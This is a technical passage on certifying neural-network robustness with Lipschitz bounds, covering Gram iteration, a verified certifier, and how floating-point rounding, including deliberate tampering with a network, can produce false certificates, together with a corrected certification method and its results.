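| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping Gram iteration early therefore gives a certified radius that is smaller but still valid. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that runs Gram iteration with exact fractions, and proved the code correct with a program verifier. On a network trained with GloRo, it certified 95.74% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original software, so the original software's estimates were nearly right for an honestly trained network. Computing with exact fractions is slow, and the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

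#### Rounding inside the network

The verified certifier still assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers, but most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Murray found pairs of inputs that break such certificates on ordinary networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search around the certified test images found none.

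An attacker who supplies the network can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the next layer's biases to cancel it. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are about 0.06 apart, so 1,000,000.02 becomes 1,000,000, and subtracting the million leaves 0 instead of 0.02. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found false certificates for 24 of them. In a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, Murray found false certificates for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

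Raising the Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Two inputs that are almost identical can round to outputs a fixed distance apart, so the rounded network has no finite constant. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and requires, for every rival class,

margin > Lε + E,

where L bounds how fast this margin can change, and E limits the total effect of rounding at the input and everywhere within ε of it. Running the network once more with 64-bit numbers gives a tighter value of E. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified.

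| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| HIGGS | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the length of the inputs relative to the certified radius. An EMNIST network with the same architecture lost only 1.2 points. The method rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and it takes milliseconds per input. It computes norms by Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with a limit on the rounding error. This cuts the preparation time from tens of hours to minutes.

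Murray's method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers, and most certificates for larger networks still assume exact arithmetic. The theory behind it covers fully connected networks whose activation functions act on each entry separately and cause no rounding. This includes ReLU but excludes sigmoid and ERNN's Weibull curve, which uses exponentials. MaxMin also causes no rounding because it only reorders numbers, but it compares entries in pairs, so the theory would have to be extended to cover it.
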